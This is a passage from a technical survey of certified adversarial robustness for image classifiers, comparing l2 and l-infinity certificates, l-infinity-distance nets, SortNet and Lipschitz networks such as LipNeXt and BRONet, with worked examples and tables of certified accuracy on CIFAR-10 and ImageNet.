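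Strong adversarial training weakened the dependence on d and eventually removed it, but clean accuracy had begun to fall by then. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was about the same at every image size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32×32. On photographs at 256×256, adversarial training gave a much better trade-off than on smaller copies of them, so extra pixels can help when they carry real detail.

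The theorems also do not cover residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output. Average pooling, which replaces groups of values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller than predicted. A competing explanation is that the problem comes from the data, because any classifier will have trouble being robust if images are spread evenly over a high-dimensional space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reply that real images aren't spread like that, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises.

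They also found that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional across networks trained in different ways, and suggested that protecting against one norm also protects against others. This can be consistent with the finding that ℓ∞ training makes gradients sparser, because the two norms will still look nearly proportional on a plot if their ratio changes by only about a tenth, as it did for frogs and ships. Shrinking the gradient in ℓ2 helps under ℓ∞, but it leaves most of the factor of √d.

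### A loose bound and a fragile network

A loose converted bound and a fragile network are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. The bound is loose if the network's true ℓ∞ radius is much larger than m/√(2d). The network is fragile if its true ℓ∞ radius is smaller than the threat model requires. Against a threat of 8/255, the one-pixel classifier with f(x) = 0.5 has a very loose bound but is robust. The all-pixel classifier with the same score has an exact bound but is fragile. If its score were 3, its bound would still be exact, but its radius would be 13.8/255 and it would be robust. A network with a converted radius of 0.65/255 and a true radius of 2/255 has both problems, because its bound is three times too small and it is still fragile against the 8/255 threat.

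To first order, the looseness splits into two factors:

√(2d) / ‖g‖₁ = (√2 / ‖g‖₂) × (√d · ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁).

The ℓ2 certificate already includes the factor √2/‖g‖₂, which reflects how far the gradient falls short of the slope the design allows. The other factor comes from the conversion and is only 1.25 at the Gaussian density. If a network's gradients are that dense and its ℓ2 certificate is close to its true ℓ2 radius, the converted ℓ∞ radius will also be close to the true ℓ∞ radius. Nearly all of the √d would then be a real weakness of the classifier.

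The ℓ2 certificate is tighter for some networks than for others. Trockman and Kolter trained an orthogonal network that was certifiably robust on 59.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and withstood their attacks on 65.1%. At most 6% of the images are therefore robust but not certified. For a second network, they rescaled the pixel values before the first layer, which raised the Lipschitz bound to about 4.1. The certified share fell to 38.7%, but the network still withstood attacks on 62.0% of the images. If this second network's certificate were converted to ℓ∞, much of the looseness could come from the ℓ2 bound. All the attacks were in ℓ2, so the results do not show how fragile either network is under ℓ∞.

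A local gradient can help prove fragility. It predicts that the class will change once every value has moved by about m/‖g‖₁ in the direction opposite its slope. If the network assigns the altered image a different class, the robust radius is no larger than that step, even if the gradient was inaccurate farther from the original image. If the class stays the same, a better attack may still succeed.

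The gradient at one point cannot prove robustness, because it may be much larger a short distance away. Take f(x) = 0.5 − max(0, w·x), where all the weights are 1/√d, and an image where w·x = −0.001. The gradient there is zero, which suggests that no small change matters, but raising every value by 2.3/255 lowers the score to zero. Sampling more points does not prove robustness either. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) attacks every test image and records the largest ratio of output change to input change, which gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The largest ‖g‖₁ over a test set also gives only a lower bound.

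It is harder to show that a converted bound is loose than that a network is fragile, because one successful attack proves fragility, while looseness requires a proof that no attack works at some radius well beyond m/√(2d). A gradient can help with such a proof only if there is also a limit on how fast it changes. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses an ℓ∞ bound in which the score can rise by at most ε‖g‖₁ + ½ · K · d · ε², where K limits how fast the gradient g changes in ℓ2. The second term grows with d rather than √d, and no finite K exists for a network whose gradient jumps, as it does with ReLU and MaxMin.

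## Why does a network built for ℓ∞ certify so little under ℓ2?

A network built for ℓ∞ with margin m has a certified ℓ∞ radius of m/2. Because ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, m/2 is also a valid ℓ2 radius, but a very small one for that norm.

Whether a better argument could raise this figure depends on the gradient again. The ℓ∞ design limits the ℓ1 norm of each score's gradient to 1, whereas an ℓ2 guarantee needs a limit on the ℓ2 norm. The two are related by

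‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁,

with equality exactly when g has at most one non-zero entry. If the gradients were dense, the ℓ2 slope could be up to √d times smaller than the design allows, and the ℓ2 radius correspondingly larger. But in an ℓ∞-distance net, the gradient of every score has a single non-zero entry.

### Each score follows one input value

The neuron returns the largest of the differences |xᵢ − wᵢ|, plus a constant. Suppose the seventh difference is the largest and x₇ is above w₇. Near this input, the output equals x₇ plus a constant, so small changes to the other input values have no effect.

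A neuron in the second layer does the same with the outputs of the first. Near the input, it equals one of those outputs, possibly negated, plus a constant. That output is itself one input value, possibly negated, plus a constant, so the second-layer neuron has this form too. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so every score has the form ±xᵢ + c near almost every input, however deep the network is. The exceptions are inputs where two differences tie for the largest, because the score switches there from one input value to another.

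This result follows from the definition of the neuron. Zhang, Cai and colleagues report it for a single neuron, as an obstacle to training. When they trained a network directly, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed in one pass through the data. So they start with ℓp-distance neurons at p = 8, whose gradients are spread over many entries, and gradually raise p. They set p to infinity for the last epochs, so the finished network still has gradients with a single nonzero entry.

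A gradient whose only non-zero entry is ±1 has norm 1 in every ℓp norm. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 can move the score by 0.01 by changing only the one input value that affects it. An ℓ∞ attacker who may change all 3,072 values by 0.01 each can't move the score any further.

### Two layers by hand

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* gives a two-layer construction small enough to compute on paper. The first layer measures the ℓ∞ distance from the input to each stored example. The second layer gives each class a score equal to minus the distance to the nearest stored example of that class.

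Take inputs with three values, one stored cat (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), one stored dog (0.3, 0.9, 0.5), and the input x = (0.3, 0.3, 0.5). The first layer gives

- distance to the cat: max(0.2, 0, 0) = 0.2
- distance to the dog: max(0, 0.6, 0) = 0.6.

In the second layer, the cat neuron stores the vector (4, 0) and the dog neuron stores (0, 4). Each adds the constant −4:

- cat score: max(|0.2 − 4|, |0.6 − 0|) − 4 = 3.8 − 4 = −0.2
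- dog score: max(|0.2 − 0|, |0.6 − 4|) − 4 = 3.4 − 4 = −0.6.

Any sufficiently large number could replace the 4. The network predicts "cat" with a margin of 0.4, so its certified radius is 0.2 in ℓ∞ and, by conversion, 0.2 in ℓ2.

Increasing the first input value lowers the cat score at the same rate, and increasing the second raises the dog score. The gap between the scores therefore has gradient (−1, −1, 0), with an ℓ1 norm of 2 and an ℓ2 norm of √2. If an attacker raises both values by 0.2, both distances become 0.4 and the scores tie, so the ℓ∞ certificate is exact. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.283, and checking the cases shows that no shorter one produces a tie. The converted ℓ2 certificate is therefore too small by a factor of √2.

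If the stored dog is (0.9, 0.3, 0.5) instead, the distances, scores and margin stay the same, but both scores now change with the first input value, in opposite directions. The gap between them has gradient (−2, 0, 0). Raising the first value from 0.3 to 0.5 makes both distances 0.4, with a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.2. The converted certificate is exact here, so no rule that uses only the margin can guarantee an ℓ2 radius larger than m/2 for ℓ∞-distance nets in general.

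The gap between two scores has an ℓ2 slope of √2 if the scores follow different input values, and 2 if they follow the same value in opposite directions. If they follow the same value in the same direction, the slope is zero and the gap does not change until one of the scores switches. Judged by local slopes, a more careful ℓ2 analysis would usually gain a factor of at most √2.

### How far the local slope can mislead

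A slope is only accurate close to the input, and in these networks that region can be tiny. An attacker can reduce an ℓ∞ distance by shrinking the largest difference, but only until it falls to the size of the second largest. The attacker then has to change two input values, then three, which takes a larger ℓ2 perturbation.

In principle, this can make an ℓ∞-distance net far more robust in ℓ2 than its gradient suggests. Zhang, Cai and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ arbitrarily closely on a bounded set of inputs. The mean of all d input values is such a function. Its partial derivatives are all 1/d, so its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of only 1/√d.

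Suppose a two-class network very closely approximates the mean of an image's 3,072 values and compares it with a threshold. If the mean is 0.1 above the threshold, the certified radius is about 0.1 in both norms, since there is only one score. But lowering the mean by 0.1 takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at least 5.5, so the converted ℓ2 certificate would be about 55 times too small. This happens even though the network's gradient has one non-zero entry almost everywhere, because the score depends on one input value for only a very short distance before it switches to another.

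The proof of the approximation theorem places a grid of points over the input space and handles them one after another, so for images it would need an astronomical number of layers, while the networks that Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained have five or six. The theorem rules out a general proof that ℓ∞-distance nets are fragile in ℓ2, but it gives little reason to expect a trained one to be robust in ℓ2.

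Averaging is bad for ℓ∞ robustness, although a network of weighted sums could compute a mean in a single step. Suppose the task is to tell whether any pixel in a black-and-white image is white. The mean is 0 for an all-black image and 1/d for an image with one white pixel, so a classifier based on it can have an ℓ∞ radius of at most 1/(2d) on both, or 0.04/255 at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The maximum is 0 for the first image and 1 for the second, which allows a radius of 0.5. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that on suitable datasets of this kind, no network built from ℓ∞-limited weighted sums and ordinary activation functions can achieve a radius larger than 1/(2d). An ℓ∞-distance neuron avoids this limit by taking a maximum, which also leaves its gradient with one non-zero entry.

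### What SortNet changes

A SortNet neuron takes a weighted sum of its sorted inputs, so its output depends on several of them at once. In the version that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained, the k-th weight is (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.25, the weights are 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and so on. At test time, each neuron uses only the ten largest entries of the sorted list, because the remaining weights are negligible.

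The gradient of a first-layer neuron contains these same weights, up to sign. Their absolute values sum to at most 1, as the ℓ∞ guarantee requires, but the ℓ2 norm is smaller. Summing the squares as a geometric series gives

τ = √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

Later layers cannot raise this figure. The gradient of a second-layer neuron is a weighted sum of first-layer gradients, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. By the triangle inequality, its ℓ2 norm is no larger than the largest of theirs, and so at most τ. The same holds for every layer above. The gap between two scores can therefore fall by at most 2τ‖δ‖₂, which proves an ℓ2 radius of

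m / (2τ)

instead of m/2. The built-in certificate does not include this gain, since it uses only the ℓ1 limit on the weights. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report the values of ρ and the ℓ∞ radii in the table. The last two columns follow from the formula for τ.

| SortNet trained for | ρ | τ | ℓ2 radius by conversion | ℓ2 radius using τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.1 | 0.136 |
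| MNIST, ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.3 | 0.387 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 2/255 | 2.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 8/255 | 9.3/255 |

The gain requires nothing extra, but it is small because the weights fall off so quickly. Even at ρ = 0.5, the largest value tried, τ is 0.58, the same as for a neuron that averages three inputs equally.

The true slopes may be lower than τ. If the neurons feeding into each layer all followed different input values, each layer would multiply the ℓ2 norm by τ. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network with ρ = 0.15, the norm would fall to 0.40. If the two leading scores also followed different values, an image certified at exactly 8/255 in ℓ∞ would have a first-order ℓ2 radius of about 28/255. Slopes of opposite sign could cancel and lower the norm further, but 28/255 is already an optimistic estimate, and it is below 36/255,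 the smallest of the usual ℓ2 test radii.

### A ceiling of 0.5

Better training cannot raise the converted radius indefinitely, because pixel values have a limited range. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ distance D between two images is at most 1. Suppose a network assigns the images different classes, with certified ℓ∞ radii r₁ and r₂. If r₁ + r₂ were larger than D, some point on the straight line between them would lie within both radii, and the network would have to give it both classes. Therefore

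r₁ + r₂ ≤ D ≤ 1,

and the two radii cannot both exceed 0.5. Conversion to ℓ2 leaves the numbers unchanged, so the converted ℓ2 radii cannot both exceed 0.5 either.

One of the two radii may be above 0.5 if the other is below, but neither can exceed 1. On MNIST, researchers often use an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, as in the faulty certifier that Brau and colleagues describe. Every ℓ∞-native network therefore has zero converted certified accuracy at that radius, unless it gives the same answer for all images. A network certified directly in ℓ2 does not have this limit, because two images can each have an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 if they are at least 3.16 apart in ℓ2. Ten pixels that are black in one image and white in the other are enough for that.

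Some pairs of real images are too close together for both to be certified to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* lists a separation of 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, meaning that any two images with different labels are more than twice that far apart in ℓ∞. If the closest CIFAR-10 pair is only just that far apart, a network that classifies both correctly can certify at least one of them only to about 0.106, or 27/255. It then could not reach an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on every image by converting its ℓ∞ certificates. Most images are presumably farther from the nearest image with a different label, so we can infer little from this about certified accuracy over a whole test set.

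The ceiling is low because ℓ∞ distance does not depend on how many values differ. Two black-and-white images are 1 apart in ℓ∞ whether they differ in one pixel or in a hundred. In ℓ2, images that differ in a hundred pixels are 10 apart, which is far enough for each to have a radius of 5.

The ceiling applies only to the certificate, so the true ℓ2 radius can be higher. Suppose the nearest-example network stores just these two images, one per class, and the input is one of them. The margin is 1 and the certified radius is 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can move one of the hundred pixels 0.99 of the way towards its value in the other image, and each of the other 99 pixels 0.01 of the way. The largest difference from either stored image is then 0.99, so the scores tie. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.995, the smallest that produces a tie. The converted certificate is therefore about half the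 true radius. The remaining factor of about five is a real weakness of the classifier, because a rule that compared ℓ2 distances to the same two images would have a radius of 5.

### The missing ℓ2 tests

No published work appears to evaluate an ℓ∞-native network under ℓ2, either by attack or by a certificate designed for ℓ2. Zhang, Cai and colleagues tested their network only under ℓ∞. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues list their exclusive focus on ℓ∞ as a limitation.

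In *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025) use ℓ∞-distance neurons to classify persistence diagrams, which summarise the shape of a cloud of data points as a set of points in the plane. They also measure perturbations by the largest change, using the bottleneck distance, which is roughly the farthest that any point must move to turn one diagram into another. Their network classified 79.6% of test examples correctly and certified 74.6% at a distance of 0.1.

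The ℓ∞ results do not show how robust these networks are under ℓ2. SortNet withstood an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on 41.5% of CIFAR-10 test images and certified 40.4%, so its ℓ∞ certificate is nearly tight at that radius. But a successful attack may change all 3,072 values and have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, which is 55 times the converted certificate. The attack shows only that the image's ℓ2 radius is no larger than that norm.

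An ℓ2 test would need an attack suited to these networks. Standard attacks follow the gradient, but in an ℓ∞-distance net the gradient of each score involves only one input value, and a very small step can change which one. An attack might therefore fail even when a damaging perturbation exists. A quick first check would be to find the input values that the two highest scores depend on and change only those. If the prediction changes at an ℓ2 distance close to m/2, the converted certificate is nearly exact for that image.

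## What is left of published certified accuracies after conversion?

Researchers publish certified accuracy at a few standard radii, and these rarely match the radius a conversion calls for. But certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so a published figure is still an upper limit on the accuracy at any larger radius.

On CIFAR-10, converting an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 110.9/255, or 0.435. The largest of the usual ℓ2 test radii, 108/255, is slightly smaller, so a network's certified accuracy at 108/255 is a close upper bound on its converted accuracy at 2/255. An ℓ∞ target of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 443/255, or 1.74, about four times the largest usual test radius.

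An ℓ∞ certificate converts to an ℓ2 certificate of the same radius. An ℓ∞-native network therefore needs an ℓ∞ certificate of 36/255 to reach the smallest ℓ2 benchmark. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is an upper limit on its certified accuracy at 36/255, but the true figure may be much lower because the radius is so much larger.

### ℓ2 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for three ℓ2 designs, as percentages of test images. Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt, and Lai and colleagues built BRONet. AOL, an older design, rescales its weight matrices, which makes them nearly orthogonal. "Generated data" means extra training images from a diffusion model. BRONet used 4 million of them, compared with 50,000 real images.

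| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet-L | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
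| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The last column gives the upper limit on converted accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255. The largest LipNeXt's accuracy falls by 12.8 points between ℓ2 radii of 72/255 and 108/255. At that rate, it would lose about one more point by 110.9/255, leaving roughly 55% at ℓ∞ 2/255.

In 2022, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used SortNet, an architecture built for ℓ∞, to certify 56.94% of test images at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255, with a separate network for each radius. The best converted ℓ2 result today is still slightly below SortNet's.

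Ordinary ReLU networks have since overtaken SortNet at 2/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 65.08%. Its method trains a teacher network on attacked images, then trains a second network to give the teacher's answers even when the second network's own input has been attacked. The second network's loss also includes a penalty based on interval arithmetic, which bounds the values each neuron could take under any allowed perturbation. After training, a verifier tries to prove robustness for each image separately. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 64.43% with a related method that trains the second network's internal features to resemble the teacher's.

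The next table puts these figures beside the converted ones. It also includes the best randomized smoothing results that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues knew of in 2022, converted from ℓ2 by the same factor of √d.

| CIFAR-10 result | Certified in | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, ReLU network and verifier | ℓ∞ | 65.08 | 35.84 |
| De Palma, ReLU network and verifier | ℓ∞ | 64.43 | 35.05 |
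| SortNet | ℓ∞ | 56.94 | 40.39 |
| Randomized smoothing | ℓ2, converted | 62.6 | 25.2 |
| LipNeXt, 512M, generated data | ℓ2, converted | at most 55.8 | – |
| LipNeXt, 64M | ℓ2, converted | at most 45.9 | – |
| BRONet-L | ℓ2, converted | at most 42.5 | at most 21.0 |

Randomized smoothing reaches 62.6% certified accuracy at 2/255 even after the full √d conversion. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, but the result shows that conversion alone does not make an ℓ2 certificate uncompetitive at this radius. The deterministic ℓ2 networks trail partly because they certify fewer images even before conversion, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.435.

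### At 8/255 almost nothing remains

SortNet's 40.39% is still the highest figure at 8/255 in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, 4.55 points above their own network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius, but also cites work in which generated training data improved 1-Lipschitz networks, so SortNet's figure may no longer be the record.

The tables for the ℓ2 networks stop at a radius of 108/255, but the required radius is 443/255. A straight line through the last two certified accuracies for the largest LipNeXt reaches zero at about 265/255. Real curves usually flatten as they approach zero, so a few images may keep certificates beyond that radius.

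A converted certificate of 8/255 requires a margin of 2.46 from a 1-Lipschitz network. Lai and colleagues plotted the margins of networks trained with three different loss functions, and no training image had a margin above 2.0. By the usual margin formula, those networks could not certify any of their training images at 8/255. Lai and colleagues attribute this limit to the low capacity of Lipschitz networks, which cannot give every image a large margin at once.

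The 21.0% for BRONet-L in the table is the share of test images that the network still classified correctly under an attack that could change every value by up to 8/255. No valid certificate at that radius can cover more images than that.

Converted certificates are just as weak on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 2.8. Randomized smoothing certified about 12% of the digits at that ℓ∞ radius, while SortNet certified 98.14%.

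### Larger images

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs, and the usual ℓ∞ test radius is 1/255. Covering that ℓ∞ ball takes an ℓ2 radius of 110.9/255, the same as for 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The 256M LipNeXt, trained without generated data, certifies 18.0% at the slightly smaller ℓ2 radius of 108/255. At ℓ∞ 1/255, SortNet certified 18.18% in 2022, and Melis and colleagues now certify 28.19%. The three results rank in the same order as on CIFAR-10, and on both datasets the converted ℓ2 result is about ten points below the current best.

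On full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, using two separately trained networks of two billion parameters each. Lai and colleagues certify 40.7%, 30.3% and 21.6% at the three usual radii, using two million generated images. For 224×224 images, an ℓ2 radius of 1 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. An ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.52, where Hu and colleagues' certified accuracy can be at most 22.4%.

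Direct ℓ∞ results exist for ImageNet shrunk to 64×64. De Palma certifies 14.12% of those images at 1/255, up from SortNet's 9.54%. These results don't show that the ℓ2 network is better under ℓ∞, even though they are lower than 22.4%. The smaller images carry less detail for telling a thousand classes apart, and 22.4% is only an upper limit for a radius 1.5 times the one tested.

### ℓ∞ networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255

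SortNet certifies 40.39% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so its converted accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 can be no higher than that. The smallest LipNeXt certifies 71.2% at the same ℓ2 radius, with about half as many parameters and no generated data. SortNet, which is built for ℓ∞, is therefore at least 30.8 points behind.

The real gap is probably much wider. SortNet's accuracy falls from 54.84% on clean images to 40.39% at 8/255. If it kept losing the same number of points for every further 8/255, it would reach zero before 31/255. If it instead kept losing the same fraction of its remaining accuracy, about 14% of images would still have a certificate at 36/255. A sharper ℓ2 bound, which uses the ℓ2 norm of the network's sorted weights, lowers the required ℓ∞ certificate to about 31/255 and raises this estimate to about 17%.

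The training procedure also gives little reason to expect large certificates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use a loss whose main term drops to zero once an image's margin exceeds 48/255, which corresponds to a certified radius of 24/255. A second term still rewards larger margins, but its weight falls a hundredfold during training. A certificate of 36/255 is 50% larger than the largest radius the main term rewards.

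The ReLU networks' certificates do no better when converted. A verifier proves robustness only at the radius it is given, so a proof at ℓ∞ 2/255 gives an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255. Running the verifier again at ℓ∞ 36/255 could not help much, because the network that Melis and colleagues trained for 8/255 withstands attacks on only 36.69% of images at 8/255, and that share can only be lower at 36/255.

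### What else differs between these networks

Much of the apparent closeness at 2/255 comes from generated data, which raised the 256M LipNeXt from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255 and by 6 points at 36/255. None of the deterministic ℓ∞ figures above relies on it. Without generated data, the best converted result at 2/255 is at most 49.0%, from AOL, 8 points below SortNet and 16 below the network of Melis and colleagues.

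Model size explains less. SortNet has about 121 million parameters on CIFAR-10, roughly twice as many as the smallest LipNeXt. Without generated data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. The larger model did better at every radius only when generated images were added to the training data.

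The radius a network is trained for strongly affects its accuracy. AOL beats every other network in the table at 108/255 without generated data, but its clean accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of the smallest LipNeXt. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. BRONet was trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 108/255. A network trained for 443/255 would presumably certify more images at ℓ∞ 8/255 than the published ones do, but with much lower clean accuracy. The ℓ∞ results have an advantage in this comparison because they come from networks trained for the radius being tested.

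The certificates also differ in how they are computed. A Lipschitz network needs one evaluation per image, while De Palma allows the verifier up to 600 seconds. SortNet's 56.94% comes from a version with a small ordinary network on top, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues certify with interval arithmetic. The pure architecture reached 56.67%. Both figures are the best of eight runs, whereas De Palma reports an average over six. The median for the version with the ordinary network was 56.47%, so reporting the best run makes little difference.

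### How much of the gap is real fragility?

Lai and colleagues attacked BRONet-L under ℓ∞ with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Their results provide evidence on whether the converted figures are low because the networks are fragile or because the bounds are loose. The certified column for BRONet-L gives its converted upper limits.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ radius | Withstands attack | Certified |
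|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-L | 81.6 | 2/255 | 68.8 | at most 42.5 |
| Melis and colleagues, trained for 2/255 | 79.21 | 2/255 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| BRONet-L | 81.6 | 8/255 | 21.0 | at most 21.0 |
| Melis and colleagues, trained for 8/255 | 53.69 | 8/255 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

At 2/255, BRONet-L withstands attacks about as often as the best certified ℓ∞ network, although its designers built it for ℓ2. Its certified accuracy after conversion is at least 26 percentage points lower than its accuracy under attack. For each image that withstands the attack but isn't certified, either the proof is too weak or a stronger attack would succeed. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust on an image. The adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues withstands attacks on 72.41% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds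 for each.

Most of the gap between BRONet's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy exists before any conversion. Lai and colleagues also attacked a smaller version, BRONet-M, under ℓ2. At a radius of 108/255, it withstood attacks on 62.6% of images but was certified on only 40.4%, a difference of 22 points. Converting to ℓ∞ seems to add about five more. At this radius, the looseness of the ℓ2 bound itself appears to be a larger problem than the extra looseness under ℓ∞, which Lai and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

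These attacks also give a rough estimate of how dense the network's gradients are. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε does as much damage as an ℓ2 attack of size ε‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the gap between two scores. BRONet-L's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 is 68.8%. BRONet-M's accuracy under ℓ2 attack falls from 69.7% at 72/255 to 62.6% at 108/255, so it reaches 68.8% at about 77/255. If BRONet-L responds similarly to ℓ2 attacks, an ℓ∞ attack of 2/255 is about as damaging to it as an ℓ2 attack of 77/255. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is then about 38, compared with 44 for pure noise and a maximum of 55.4.

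This estimate compares two different networks and assumes the ratio is the same for every image. Still, it suggests that ℓ2-Lipschitz networks also have dense gradients, and that conversion understates their true ℓ∞ radius by a factor of only about 1.4.

At 8/255, BRONet-L is robust on at most 21.0% of test images, because it either misclassified the rest to begin with or failed under attack. SortNet is provably robust on 40.39%. A better proof for BRONet-L could not close this 19-point gap, so the network itself is fragile at this radius. Lai and colleagues call BRONet's ℓ∞ results competitive, which is fair at 2/255 but not at 8/255.

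The training radius may account for part of this weakness. With a gradient ratio of 38, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 is about as damaging as an ℓ2 attack of length 1.2, nearly three times the radius BRONet-L was trained for. Attacking an ℓ2 network trained for that larger radius would show how much of the weakness comes from the architecture.

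## Can the same architecture be rebuilt for the other norm?

A designer who wants to avoid converting certificates between norms could keep the architecture and change only the norm in its constraint. The general theory allows this. As Brau and colleagues set out, layers that are 1-Lipschitz in any ℓp norm stack into a 1-Lipschitz network, and the margin then gives a radius in that norm. But the layers themselves are suited to particular norms. Under ℓ2, a layer can mix its inputs while preserving distances, but copying an input to several outputs increases distances, so the copies must be scaled down. Under ℓ∞, copying leaves distances unchanged, while the same kind of mixing can increase them and has to be scaled down instead. Orthogonal layers rely on mixing and layers of distance neurons rely on copying, so neither design carries over unchanged to the other norm.

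### Orthogonal layers have no useful ℓ∞ counterpart

An orthogonal layer preserves Euclidean length. Its ℓ∞ counterpart would be an n×n matrix W with ‖Wx‖∞ = ‖x‖∞ for every x, and very few matrices have this property.

Because W preserves the ℓ∞ norm, none of its rows can have an ℓ1 norm above 1. Otherwise, an input of 1s and −1s that match the signs of that row would produce an output value larger than 1. An input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere produces column j of W, so column j must contain an entry of size 1, and the rest of that entry's row must be zero. Each of the n columns therefore has such an entry in a different row, which accounts for all n rows. W has a single 1 or −1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it can only reorder the input values and flip their signs.

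These signed reorderings are the symmetries of a cube, and for three inputs there are 48 of them. Training cannot move gradually from one to the next, and none of them combines two input values into one number. The orthogonal matrices are the symmetries of a sphere, which include rotations by any angle. For 3,072 inputs they form a continuous family with about 4.7 million free parameters, which training can adjust gradually.

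Requiring orthogonal weight matrices under ℓ2 barely limits which functions a network can represent. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves that if a network's weight matrices have singular values of at most 1 and its gradient has ℓ2 norm 1 almost everywhere, each matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. Requiring the matrices to preserve the ℓ∞ norm instead would leave no weights to train.

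The practical alternative is to limit each row's ℓ1 norm to 1, as Anil and colleagues did for their ℓ∞ experiments. This shrinks most differences between inputs. For example, if all the entries of an orthogonal matrix have size 1/√n, each row has an ℓ1 norm of √n, so the designer has to divide the matrix by √n. If every input value then changes by ε with a random sign, each output typically changes by about ε/√n. With 3,072 inputs, that is a 55-fold reduction in one layer. Only a perturbation whose signs match a row changes that row's output by the full ε. A layer with more outputs than inputs can pass on every input unchanged and use the extra rows for mixtures, but the same limit applies to the mixtures.

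### Distance neurons stretch ℓ2 distances

In the opposite direction, one could take an ℓ∞-distance net and have each neuron measure an ℓ2 distance, ‖x − w‖₂ + b. Each neuron would be 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but the layer as a whole would not, because the neurons' changes add up. In general, if an input change has ℓp norm r, each of m neurons that measure ℓp distance can change by r. The ℓp norm of m changes of size r is

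m^(1/p) · r.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues used 5,120 neurons per hidden layer. At that width, each layer could stretch distances by a factor of up to 5,120 for p = 1, about 72 for p = 2, and 2.9 for p = 8. The factor is 1 only when p is infinite. Even at p = 1,000, the last value before their training procedure switches to infinity, five layers together could stretch distances by about 4%.

Over unrestricted inputs, the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly m^(1/p), whatever the stored vectors are. When the input is very far from all of them, a step directly away from one is almost directly away from the others, so all m distances grow by nearly the full length of the step. The constant may be smaller over the range of valid images, but finding out by how much would take a separate calculation for each trained network, which the design was meant to avoid.

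The designer can restore the bound by dividing every output by √m. A change that moves only one neuron then shrinks 72-fold. A change that moves all the neurons together keeps its full size, but then they all carry the same information. SortNet has the same problem because each of its neurons also processes the whole input separately. Even if each neuron's weights are limited to an ℓ2 norm of 1, the layer can still enlarge an ℓ2 change by a factor of up to √m.

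### What weighted sums cannot do under ℓ∞

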